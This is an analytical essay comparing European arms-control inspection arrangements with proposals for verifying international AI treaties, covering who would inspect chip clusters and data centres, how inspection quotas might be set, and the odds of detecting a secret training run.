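| | CFE Treaty (1990) | Open Skies Treaty | Vienna Document | Dayton Article IV agreement |
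|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who allocates | Each of two groups, among its members | All parties, by consensus, every year | Nobody; hosts accept requests in the order they arrive | The parties, with the OSCE organising inspections until 2014 |
| Who inspects | National teams, sometimes with guests | National or shared flights | National teams, with guests from up to two other states | The parties' own teams, with inspectors lent by other states until 2014 |
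| Who sees the results | The two states involved, which may share them | Any party that pays for copies | All members receive a report | The parties, and the OSCE while it monitored compliance |
| What happened under strain | The groups outlived the alliances; Russia suspended in 2007 and left in 2023 | One dispute stopped all flights in 2018; the United States and Russia left | Russia's 2014 inspections ran out by March; Russia stopped taking part in 2022 | Kept working after Montenegro's independence; no war between the parties |

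## Who would inspect under current AI treaty proposals

Inspectors under the European agreements mostly counted weapons or photographed military sites, whereas inspectors under an AI agreement would mostly check computer chips. Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, usually in large data centres. Most proposals therefore call for checks on where the chips are and what their owners use them for, but they differ on who would do the checking.

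### A treaty run by two governments

The fullest treaty text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Any country could join, but an Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate checks on compliance, and either government could veto its decisions.

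Every member would have to move any cluster with the power of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared facility under continuous monitoring. The draft bans the largest training runs. Medium-sized runs, starting at a level that 16 H100s could reach in about a week, need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. A French company training a medium-sized model in France would need permission from both countries. The two governments would also interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

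Any member can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Suppose Japan suspects a hidden data centre in China. Japan raises its concern, and China has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If Japan isn't satisfied, it can ask the Council for an inspection, but China can veto the request. If the suspected site were in South Korea, the United States and China would both have to agree to the inspection. Once the Council approves an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours to a team that both the host and Japan have accepted.

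No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, a limit that resembles the CFE Treaty's passive quota. But under the CFE Treaty a host could not refuse inspections of declared sites within its quota, whereas the United States or China could keep the number of challenge inspections on its own soil at zero. The limit is also the same for every member regardless of how many data centres it has, like the Vienna Document's limit of three inspections a year.

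The Technical Body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Other members have no right to the same access. The Council may invite selected governments to its discussions and show them sensitive material, and the Technical Body may send members summaries of its tests on AI models. A challenge team reports to the Council, so in the example, Japan would learn what the Council considered appropriate to share.

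Other members can still do some checking themselves, using their satellites and intelligence services and taking part in on-site inspections while countries move their chips into declared facilities. The draft does not specify how many of these visits each member may make. It lets any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project act against it by cyberattack or, as a last resort, military force, so a government could be allowed to attack a data centre it had no right to inspect.

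Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher et al. suggest that Taiwan could similarly declare itself bound by their proposed AI agreement and accept inspections.

The proposal gives the United States and China this role because a small Council can act quickly and because each power would probably insist on its own analysis. European governments wanted their own inspectors in 1990 for much the same reason, but under this proposal only the two powers are sure of having them. The NATO allies that rejected even a coordinating staff in 1989 might find it harder still to accept an American and a Chinese veto over their own companies.

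The plan could work with other inspectors. Another version of the text, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives more of the work to a central agency called the ISIA. In that version, members send the agency the information they gather (Article X), and the agency provides the auditors in high-risk organisations (Article IX).

### Verification without a named inspector

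In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concentrate on methods and deliberately leave open which organisations should do the checking. Their "verifier" can be a government body or a third party, and they point out that nuclear arms control has used both. They describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify an agreement alone. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

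The proposed verification methods still affect the choice of inspector. Some of the tests would run inside secure hardware and release little more than a pass or a fail, so the verifier could share the result with thirty governments without exposing anyone's model. CFE inspection reports contained far more information, and the states involved could keep them private. But both sides have to examine the monitoring devices before trusting them, so each additional government that inspects for itself adds another round of examination. Baker and colleagues also note that national intelligence findings are harder for third parties to verify, which is a problem for states that would depend on an ally's account.

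Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could check each other under a two-party agreement. Their simplest method, which could start immediately, is for international inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. They add that concentrating chips in fewer countries, for example through export controls, would reduce the number of governments that need to take part. There would also be fewer pairs of states inspecting each other, and so less need to ration inspections.

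### An agency modelled on the IAEA

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Its staff would inspect data centres only as the last of five steps. National AI safety institutes would first test models, then agree on common methods. Governments would turn these methods into standards at summits, and the agency would then try out remote monitoring. The IAEA also started slowly, agreeing on its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

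The inspectors would visit only the largest clusters. They might check a few randomly chosen racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. Checking so few would limit what they learned about a company's work. Belfield's precedent is the American pharmaceutical industry, which lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets.

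Governments would join to get chips. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to countries that did not comply with the agency's standards. A smaller state would take part mainly as a host, adopting the standards and admitting inspectors. Belfield concedes that large chip importers without strong AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent this.

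Belfield expects the agency to consist of the United States and its allies, without China, because of the rivalry between the two countries, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage. The agency would inspect friendly countries and have no access to the main rival, which is the reverse of NATO's practice under the CFE Treaty. It could stop allies from undercutting one another's safety rules, but it would give them no information about Chinese data centres.

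Others want China included from the start. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal by Robinson for American and Chinese negotiators to establish an agency, convened by the United Nations, by 2028. It also warns that diplomacy moves more slowly than AI and that the industry could capture such a body. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a US-led global AI body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

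### The Uppsala proposals

Two teams at an April 2026 research event held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre also considered who should inspect AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation, which would resemble the chemical weapons body in The Hague but rely mainly on continuous monitoring. They model this monitoring on the network of 337 facilities that detects nuclear tests. The AI version would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, plus any data companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important data centres, and would visit other sites if the data looked odd or a member asked.

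Chennery and colleagues recommend that near-term agreements rely on governments to oversee AI laboratories directly, while states lay the groundwork for an international inspectorate.

The table compares the proposals that describe the checking in some detail.

| Proposal | Who inspects | Who chooses the site | Who sees the result | How a third state takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | American and Chinese inspectors, the Technical Body and, in some cases, other members | The US-China Council, for challenge inspections | The United States and China in full; others at their discretion or the Technical Body's | Declares its chips, reports suspicions and can ask for an inspection |
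| Baker and colleagues | A government body or a third party | Left open | The verifier, sometimes only as a pass or fail | Left open |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | The agency's staff | The agency, among the largest clusters | The agency; other states learn at least whether a country complies | Adopts the standards and gains access to chips |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | The new organisation's staff | The organisation, after an anomaly, a request or on a routine schedule | The members share information | Joins as a member and can ask for an inspection |

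None of these proposals uses group quotas or divides inspections among regions or alliances. An agreement that gives the main inspection rights to two governments doesn't need to divide inspections among groups. An agency has its own staff, so its members don't compete for inspection slots. Quotas become useful only if many governments insist on sending their own inspectors, a case these proposals barely cover.

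### The evidence from past treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that an AI treaty among many states needs a new inspectorate built for the purpose. They base this on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In two-party treaties, states inspect each other in 95 per cent of the mechanisms, and institutional inspectors do the work in 4.9 per cent. In treaties with more parties, institutional inspectors do so in 47.4 per cent.

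Chennery and colleagues, who used the same 99 mechanisms, count 61 in two-party treaties, which leaves 38 in larger ones. Institutions therefore supplied the inspectors for 18 of the 38, and states inspected one another in the other 20. Inspection by other states, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against, was thus slightly more common in larger treaties, but reclassifying two mechanisms would reverse that. The teams also disagree about the number of treaties, which Chennery and colleagues put at 31. Counting mechanisms gives more weight to treaties that have several, and "multilateral" covers agreements as different as the Dayton arms control agreement, with four parties, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with 191.

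The count also shows only what negotiators chose, not how many violations each kind of inspector caught or how long each arrangement lasted. Treaties with many parties differ from two-party treaties in other ways too, since some members can't afford inspectors and many have no particular rival to watch. Whether an inspectorate would suit AI better depends on the reasons Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for it.

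One reason is doubt that states could easily organise hundreds of mutual inspections. NATO managed it in 1992 with a committee and a calendar, but the Eastern group, which had neither, used only half of its quota. Mutual inspection on this scale is possible for states that already have an alliance to run it.

Their second reason, that a neutral body's findings carry more weight, is plausible, but neutral inspectors also depend on what governments tell them. Intelligence from member states helped the IAEA in the case of Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and the agency asked for a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite United Nations sanctions.

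The third reason, continuous monitoring, is the strongest for AI. Institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. A company can change what its chips are doing within minutes, so a yearly visit would reveal little about their use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready to use now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. States can monitor a site continuously themselves, as the Americans did at the Votkinsk missile factory. But if thirty states each wanted their own equipment in every data centre, each centre would have 29 foreign sets. One shared set makes more sense, but it would need a common operator.

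Andersson Sundén and colleagues also name three ways in which AI differs from the subjects of earlier treaties:

- **Judgement.** The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Any inspector can count chips, but this kind of judgement needs experts.
- **Pay.** Inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons body earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred inspectors would cost at most $13 million a year at the lower rates and at least $50 million at the higher ones. National teams would face the same problem, with thirty governments trying to hire from the same small pool.
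- **Speed.** AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so the inspection rules would need constant revision. To avoid the fate of the 1999 CFE amendments, an AI treaty would need some body that could change the technical rules without ratification, whoever did the inspecting.

### Protection for satellites and other sensors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues wrongly conclude that an AI treaty among many states would be novel if it forbade the parties to obstruct "national technical means", such as governments' own satellites, which they use to check on one another. They base this on the database, in which all ten clauses against interfering with such means and all seven against hiding things from them come from two-party treaties.

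The CFE Treaty, with 22 signatories, contains both kinds of clause. Article XV gives each party the right to use "national or multinational technical means of verification" and forbids the others to interfere with them. It also bans concealment that impedes verification, except for cover used in normal training, maintenance or operations. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* describes the on-site inspections as working together with the means in Article XV, and Koulik and Kokoski devote a chapter to them. Article IV of the multilateral Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has similar language.

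The database may leave these treaties out or classify their clauses differently. If it omits the CFE Treaty, one of the main cases of many states inspecting one another, the 47.4 per cent is probably too high. Either way, the drafters of an AI treaty have a precedent to copy. The superintelligence draft already protects every member's technical means, in language from a two-party missile defence treaty. The CFE wording adds the word "multinational", which would cover sensors that several smaller states owned together.

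### Inspections without accusations

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual data to trigger some inspections automatically. Governments have often avoided formal challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally, and an automatic trigger would not require anyone to make an accusation.

The CFE quotas dealt with the same reluctance differently, by making visits to declared sites routine. A small state could inspect a large one without giving a reason or accusing it of anything. A quota could do the same for declared data centres. It would help less with hidden ones, since CFE hosts could refuse challenge inspections. An inspection trigger that no government could block would be more useful there, but the United States and China would have to give up the veto that the superintelligence draft offers them.

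## Applying group quotas to AI data centres

No current AI proposal uses group quotas, so an invented case is the easiest way to see how they would work. Suppose 30 states agree to limit AI training and to declare their large data centres, and they declare 120 in total. Group A has 12 states and 70 of the data centres, Group B has eight states and 35, and the other ten states belong to neither group and have 15. Arden, which leads Group A, has 40 data centres, and Belmar, which leads Group B, has 24. No other state has more than six.

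### What to count

The CFE Treaty based its quotas on a count of military units. An AI agreement could count sites, clusters or training runs, but governments could manipulate any of these counts.

A government could merge neighbouring sites to lower its quota, much as CFE states could count nearby battalions as one regiment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, treats buildings as one data centre if they have the same owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 kilometres. If a country used a similar rule to report 40 sites as 20 campuses, a 15 per cent quota would fall from six inspections a year to three. Each team could then enter a larger area but would have no more time to inspect it.

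The number of inspections would also depend on the definition of a data centre. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States alone, while Epoch AI's database of large AI data centres lists 99 worldwide. A 15 per cent quota would mean 814 inspections a year under the first count and 14 under the second.

A cluster is a set of chips connected so that they can work on one task, which makes it a better measure of what a company could train. But an owner can split a cluster on paper by changing the network settings. Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to let many data centres work on one model, so sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. They would therefore track individual chips, whose supply chain is narrow and easier to monitor.

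Most agreements would limit training runs, but a government that breaks the rules would leave the forbidden run off its list of runs. A company could also divide one run into several smaller ones or describe it as ordinary work for customers. After a run ends, inspectors can examine only the records.

The example counts sites because they are the most practical unit: they stay in one place and inspectors can visit them. Their main weakness is that they differ so much in size. Analysts measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The world's largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1,475,000, but each would count as one site.

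Negotiators could avoid this by basing quotas on computing power, as NATO's 1990 proposal based them on numbers of tanks and aircraft. With one inspection for every 100,000 H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 would add 14 inspections to its country's quota, while Horinger would add none by itself. Governments could understate how many chips they have, but inspectors can check by counting them.

### The CFE quotas applied

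The table applies the CFE percentages to the invented states, rounding down and giving every state at least one inspection.

| Host | Data centres | First 120 days (20%) | Each year of the second phase (10%) | Each later year (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 40 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Other 11 states in Group A | 30 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Belmar | 24 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Other 7 states in Group B | 11 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
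| 10 unaligned states | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **120** | **40** | **34** | **37** |

The minimum of one inspection per state accounts for most of these visits, although it made little difference in the CFE Treaty. Under the long-term rate of 15 per cent, the 28 smaller states would host 28 inspections at their 56 data centres, while Arden and Belmar would host nine at their 64. A state with one data centre would have it inspected every year, while any particular site in Belmar would have a one in eight chance of inspection each year.

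Each smaller state would also have to accept one challenge inspection of an undeclared area each year, which could add 28 visits. Challenge inspections of Arden and Belmar would count towards their quotas of six and three.

The CFE caps work poorly with such small numbers. Belmar's quota is three, and two inspections would exceed the 50 per cent cap. Arden could therefore inspect Belmar, its main rival, only once a year, while Belmar could inspect Arden three times.

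The limit of five inspections a year within a group would have no effect. Three of Belmar's allies could use up its whole quota with one inspection each, and two of Arden's allies could use up Arden's with three each. Even if all of Moscow's allies had exploited this loophole, NATO could still have made 66 inspections a year in the Soviet Union.

### Compared with pairwise and central inspection

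| Arrangement | Inspections a year | Visits to a state with one data centre | Inspecting bodies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state inspects every other once | 870 | 29 | 30 |
| CFE quotas at 15% | 37 | 1 | 3 to 30 |
| Central body, one visit to each site | 120 | 1 | 1 |
| Central body, at the IAEA's rate | about 277 | 2 or 3 | 1 |

The last row uses a figure from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly 2.3 per facility. The table leaves out the challenge inspections.

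Pairwise inspection would need more than 23 times as many visits as the quotas, yet Arden would host only 29, leaving at least 11 of its 40 sites unvisited. Group quotas avoid this waste but don't by themselves reduce the number of agencies. If each state kept one nine-person team, the largest the CFE Treaty allowed for an inspection, 270 specialists would share 37 visits a year. One agency for each group and one for the unaligned states would be enough, but states would have to let others inspect for them. Under any of these arrangements, every state would need officials to receive inspectors.

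### Catching one cheating site

Suppose one of the 120 data centres secretly trains a forbidden model, and inspectors visit 18 sites (15 per cent) chosen at random. The chance that they visit the cheating site is 18 ÷ 120, or 15 per cent. In general, if inspectors choose *n* of *N* sites without repeating any, the share of possible choices that include one particular site is:

C(*N* − 1, *n* − 1) ÷ C(*N*, *n*) = *n* ÷ *N*

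where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* sites from *N*. A longer list doesn't help, because the chance depends only on the share of sites that inspectors visit. The chance rises quickly if the violation involves more sites.

| Sites in violation, out of 120 | Chance that 18 inspections reach at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 12 | 87% |
| 24 | 99% |

The CFE quotas worked because a militarily significant violation needed many sites, whereas an AI violation may need only one. Koulik and Kokoski thought that a state hiding enough tanks to matter would have to use at least 10 to 20 per cent of its sites (the last two rows of the table).

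*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them would ban training above a set number of arithmetic operations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. At half its theoretical speed, Colossus 2 could reach the lowest limit in about 11 minutes and the highest in eight days. Horinger would need three and a half hours for the lowest and almost five months for the highest.

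Short runs create a second problem, because inspectors have to arrive while the run is under way. If they visited every site once a year on a random day, they would have about a 2 per cent chance of arriving during an eight-day run. Under a 15 per cent quota, the chance would be about 0.3 per cent. Records kept on site might reveal a finished run, but only if the company hadn't altered them.

Repeated inspections help if the cheating continues. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for company audits that also allows for inspectors visiting a site and missing the violation. If inspectors recognise a violation 80 per cent of the time, the 15 per cent quota has a 12 per cent chance of finding the cheating site in the first year, 32 per cent within three years and 47 per cent within five.

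That may be too slow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long a country has to respond to a rival's secret advance during an AI pause. In its model, a rival six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An annual quota of 15 per cent, spread evenly over the year, would reach 5.5 per cent of sites in 4.4 months. A 90 per cent chance of visiting the cheating site in that time would require 108 visits, or about 295 a year, slightly more than in the table's last row.

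Random sampling still works well for detecting missing chips, because a diversion large enough to matter involves many chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes "random return requests", in which a company must send back particular chips at short notice. If 5 per cent of a company's chips had gone missing, 60 random requests would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. This method is new, and it would not show how the remaining chips were being used.

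### Tip-offs

Other information can improve the odds a great deal. Suppose satellite images, power data or chip records narrow suspicion to ten of the 120 sites, with a 70 per cent chance that the cheating site is among them. Inspectors spend six of their 18 visits on those ten and choose the other 12 at random from the remaining 110. Their chance of visiting the cheating site is then:

0.7 × 6/10 + 0.3 × 12/110 = 45%

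If the inspectors visited all ten suspects, the chance would be 72 per cent. If the tip were worthless, and the cheating site were no more likely to be among the ten than anywhere else, the chance would stay at 15 per cent. A government that planted false clues to keep its site off the list could reduce the chance to 11 per cent if the inspectors visited six of the ten suspects, and to 7 per cent if they visited all ten. This is a good reason to keep some visits random, as Koulik and Kokoski recommended for the CFE Treaty.

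Satellites are best at finding large sites that nobody has declared. When Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched satellite images of the area and found newly cleared land and buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that cooling equipment, backup generators and a nearby substation usually distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. But Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

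Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site a tenth of that size has cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from their study alone, and they could not rule out a government deliberately hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

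Power records are less useful. A 10-megawatt data centre draws power steadily, but so do smelters and paper mills. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation to see the records. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could show what a determined government's chips were doing, so these records are unlikely to give inspectors a good reason to choose one declared site over another.

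Chip records can show that chips are missing without showing where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that researchers can trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a gap in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which is about a third of the country's AI computing power and enough to fill eight sites the size of Horinger.

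A tip about an undeclared site helps only if inspectors can go there. A refused challenge inspection would be more serious for AI than it was under the CFE Treaty, because the entire violation could take place at one hidden site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on how chips are used can't cover secret data centres.

### Most of the computing is in one country

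The two CFE groups had similar numbers of objects, but AI computing power is much less evenly divided. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of it since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database, which together have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, are all in the United States. The database covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent, so it may miss many smaller sites.

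If computing power determined quotas, the United States would host 72 of every 100 inspections and China ten. Under the 50 per cent cap, China could carry out up to 36 inspections in the United States, while the United States could carry out up to five in China. The United States would be unlikely to agree to that.

The Open Skies Treaty offers a better model because its quotas were negotiated and gave the United States the same 42 flights as Russia and Belarus together. Negotiators could likewise give the United States and China equal quotas. Each American site would then be less likely to be inspected than each Chinese one, but the agreement could compensate by sending inspectors to the largest sites first.

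### States outside the groups

The CFE Treaty had no unaligned members, and only its two groups had the right to allocate inspections. In the example, the ten unaligned states could form a third group. If the inspections each group hosts were divided between the other two in proportion to their data centres, Groups A and B would carry out 15 inspections each, and the ten unaligned states would share seven. If they were divided equally, the unaligned states would carry out 13 or 14 and Group A only ten, so the choice of formula would be a major dispute.

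A better European precedent is the yearly Open Skies meeting, where states could request flights without joining a side. Sharing visits to a popular host would be easier with seven inspections than with 42 flights. An AI agreement could let a majority approve the result of such a meeting, so that one dispute could not stop all inspections, as one stopped the flights in 2018.

### Allies who go easy on each other

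The CFE Treaty's main protection, the cap of five inspections, would be useless with quotas this small. NATO members' agreement not to inspect each other worked better, but the treaty did not require it.

Inspections by a state's own group should not count towards its quota. This simple change would solve most of the problem, because allies could visit as often as they liked without reducing the number of visits from rivals. Allies could also take a guest inspector from another group, as NATO teams did under the *Protocol on Inspection* from 1993, so that their visits would add evidence a rival could trust.

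### Too few experts

Few people can judge whether a data centre is hiding a training run, whereas hundreds of military officers learned to count tanks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scale of assurance for AI audits. The scale's creators consider the highest level, which combines short-notice inspections with hardware checks, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

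European states stretched their supply of inspectors through mixed teams and joint courses. This would work for AI as well, and remote inspection could stretch the supply further. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes video walkthroughs in which an auditor tells someone at the site where to point the camera. It rates their reliability as medium, compared with high for in-person visits. But if all thirty states borrowed the same few dozen experts, their nominally separate teams would depend on the same judgement, which comes close to having a central inspectorate.

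### Private companies and their secrets

The CFE inspectors visited armies, which had to obey their governments. AI data centres mostly belong to companies, so each government would need a domestic law that lets foreign officials in. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

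Companies have good reason to worry about visitors. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that when American and Chinese companies rent space in the same building, a person with physical access could plant a spying device or alter the hardware. Several CFE rules would help. Escorts examined all the equipment inspectors brought and could impound anything capable of more than the inspection required. A state could strike any individual from another state's list of inspectors, and the other state could not refuse. These rules would work for data centres almost unchanged, except that the CFE Treaty let inspectors carry cameras and laptops, which a company would probably want to supply itself.

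The CFE practice of covering sensitive equipment would transfer less well to AI data centres. Under the *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, inspectors could have the doors of a suspicious armoured vehicle opened and look in from outside, while the host covered any sensitive equipment. They only needed to see whether an infantry squad would fit, and a host could cover a radio without making the tank count less certain. An inspector can also count covered chips, but must learn something about the software to know what the chips are doing. According to an article in War on the Rocks, each extra measure of assurance about AI may expose valuable information, and limiting the exposure leaves more doubt.

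Foreign ownership also complicates quotas. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* treats a data centre's location, owner, workloads and host country as separate sources of risk. Under the CFE Treaty, American units in Germany counted towards the American quota, and American officers led the escort at American sites. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia could likewise count towards the American quota, with American officials escorting the inspectors. This rule would be harder to apply if a Chinese company rented the chips, because outsiders often don't know who is using a data centre.

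### Results that expire

Unlike tanks, AI chips can change use between inspections, because new software can switch them from serving customers to training a model. Lists of sites would also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would more than triple between yearly declarations. Monthly declarations could keep the lists current, and the CFE Treaty set a precedent by requiring notices of changes between its annual reports.

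The European treaties' closest solution for software is the certification of Open Skies aircraft. Once an aircraft was certified, monitors needed to make only a simple check on each flight. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could certify a data centre's hardware in the same way and then check that nobody had changed it.

Scher and Thiergart describe a limit that would suit this approach. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. They could answer customers' questions but could not efficiently take part in a large training run, whatever software they ran. As with the CFE Treaty's two-metre door rule, inspectors would measure something physical instead of judging intentions, and they would not need to see any code. Somebody would still have to watch the cables between visits, and small training runs would remain possible within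 each group.

### The case for group quotas

The best argument for group quotas is that they protect sovereignty. A government that fears a rival's AI programme would send its own inspectors, choose the sites and keep its own evidence. Baker and colleagues warn that verification with too few safeguards could centralise information and power, and they want several parties to approve any enforcement. Under group quotas, no single organisation would hold everyone's inspection reports, so a spy could not get them all by penetrating one target.

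The system could also start quickly. CFE inspections began 20 months after the treaty was signed, even though the Soviet Union broke up in between. The IAEA took more than a decade to settle its model for inspections. Counting chips and checking seals requires no new technology. But the CFE states had a head start, because many of their officers had already carried out inspections under the INF Treaty or the Stockholm agreement. No government has comparable experience of inspecting foreign data centres.

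Small states would gain the most influence. An unaligned state with one data centre would have a share in seven inspections a year, including some in Arden and Belmar. Under the draft superintelligence agreement, it could only ask for an inspection, and the United States or China could refuse. The ten unaligned states would average less than one visit a year each, so the right would be more useful if the agreement also copied Open Skies and let every member obtain the results.

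### The case against

The most serious objection is that a company could start a forbidden run the day after its yearly inspection. Raising the quota to 100 per cent would ensure that a single cheating site was inspected each year, and would take only 120 inspections, less than half the number NATO had to carry out in the first 120 days of the CFE Treaty. But catching a run that began between visits would take continuous monitoring, and therefore a common operator.

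The small number of data centres also removes much of the need for quotas. The CFE Treaty covered about 3,400 objects, far more than inspectors could visit, so states had to ration their visits and argue over who would make them. With 120 data centres, inspectors could visit every site. States would still have to decide who inspects Belmar, but that dispute would involve only a few visits to one or two countries, and a system of group quotas is too elaborate a way to settle it.

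The groups would also be hard to change, as Poland's position under the CFE Treaty showed. Countries' alignments on AI could shift faster, because they may choose partners based on who sells them chips. If a Group B state switched to Arden's chips and joined Arden's camp, it would keep its right to inspect Arden on Belmar's behalf, but in practice Belmar would lose an inspector without any change in the treaty's text.
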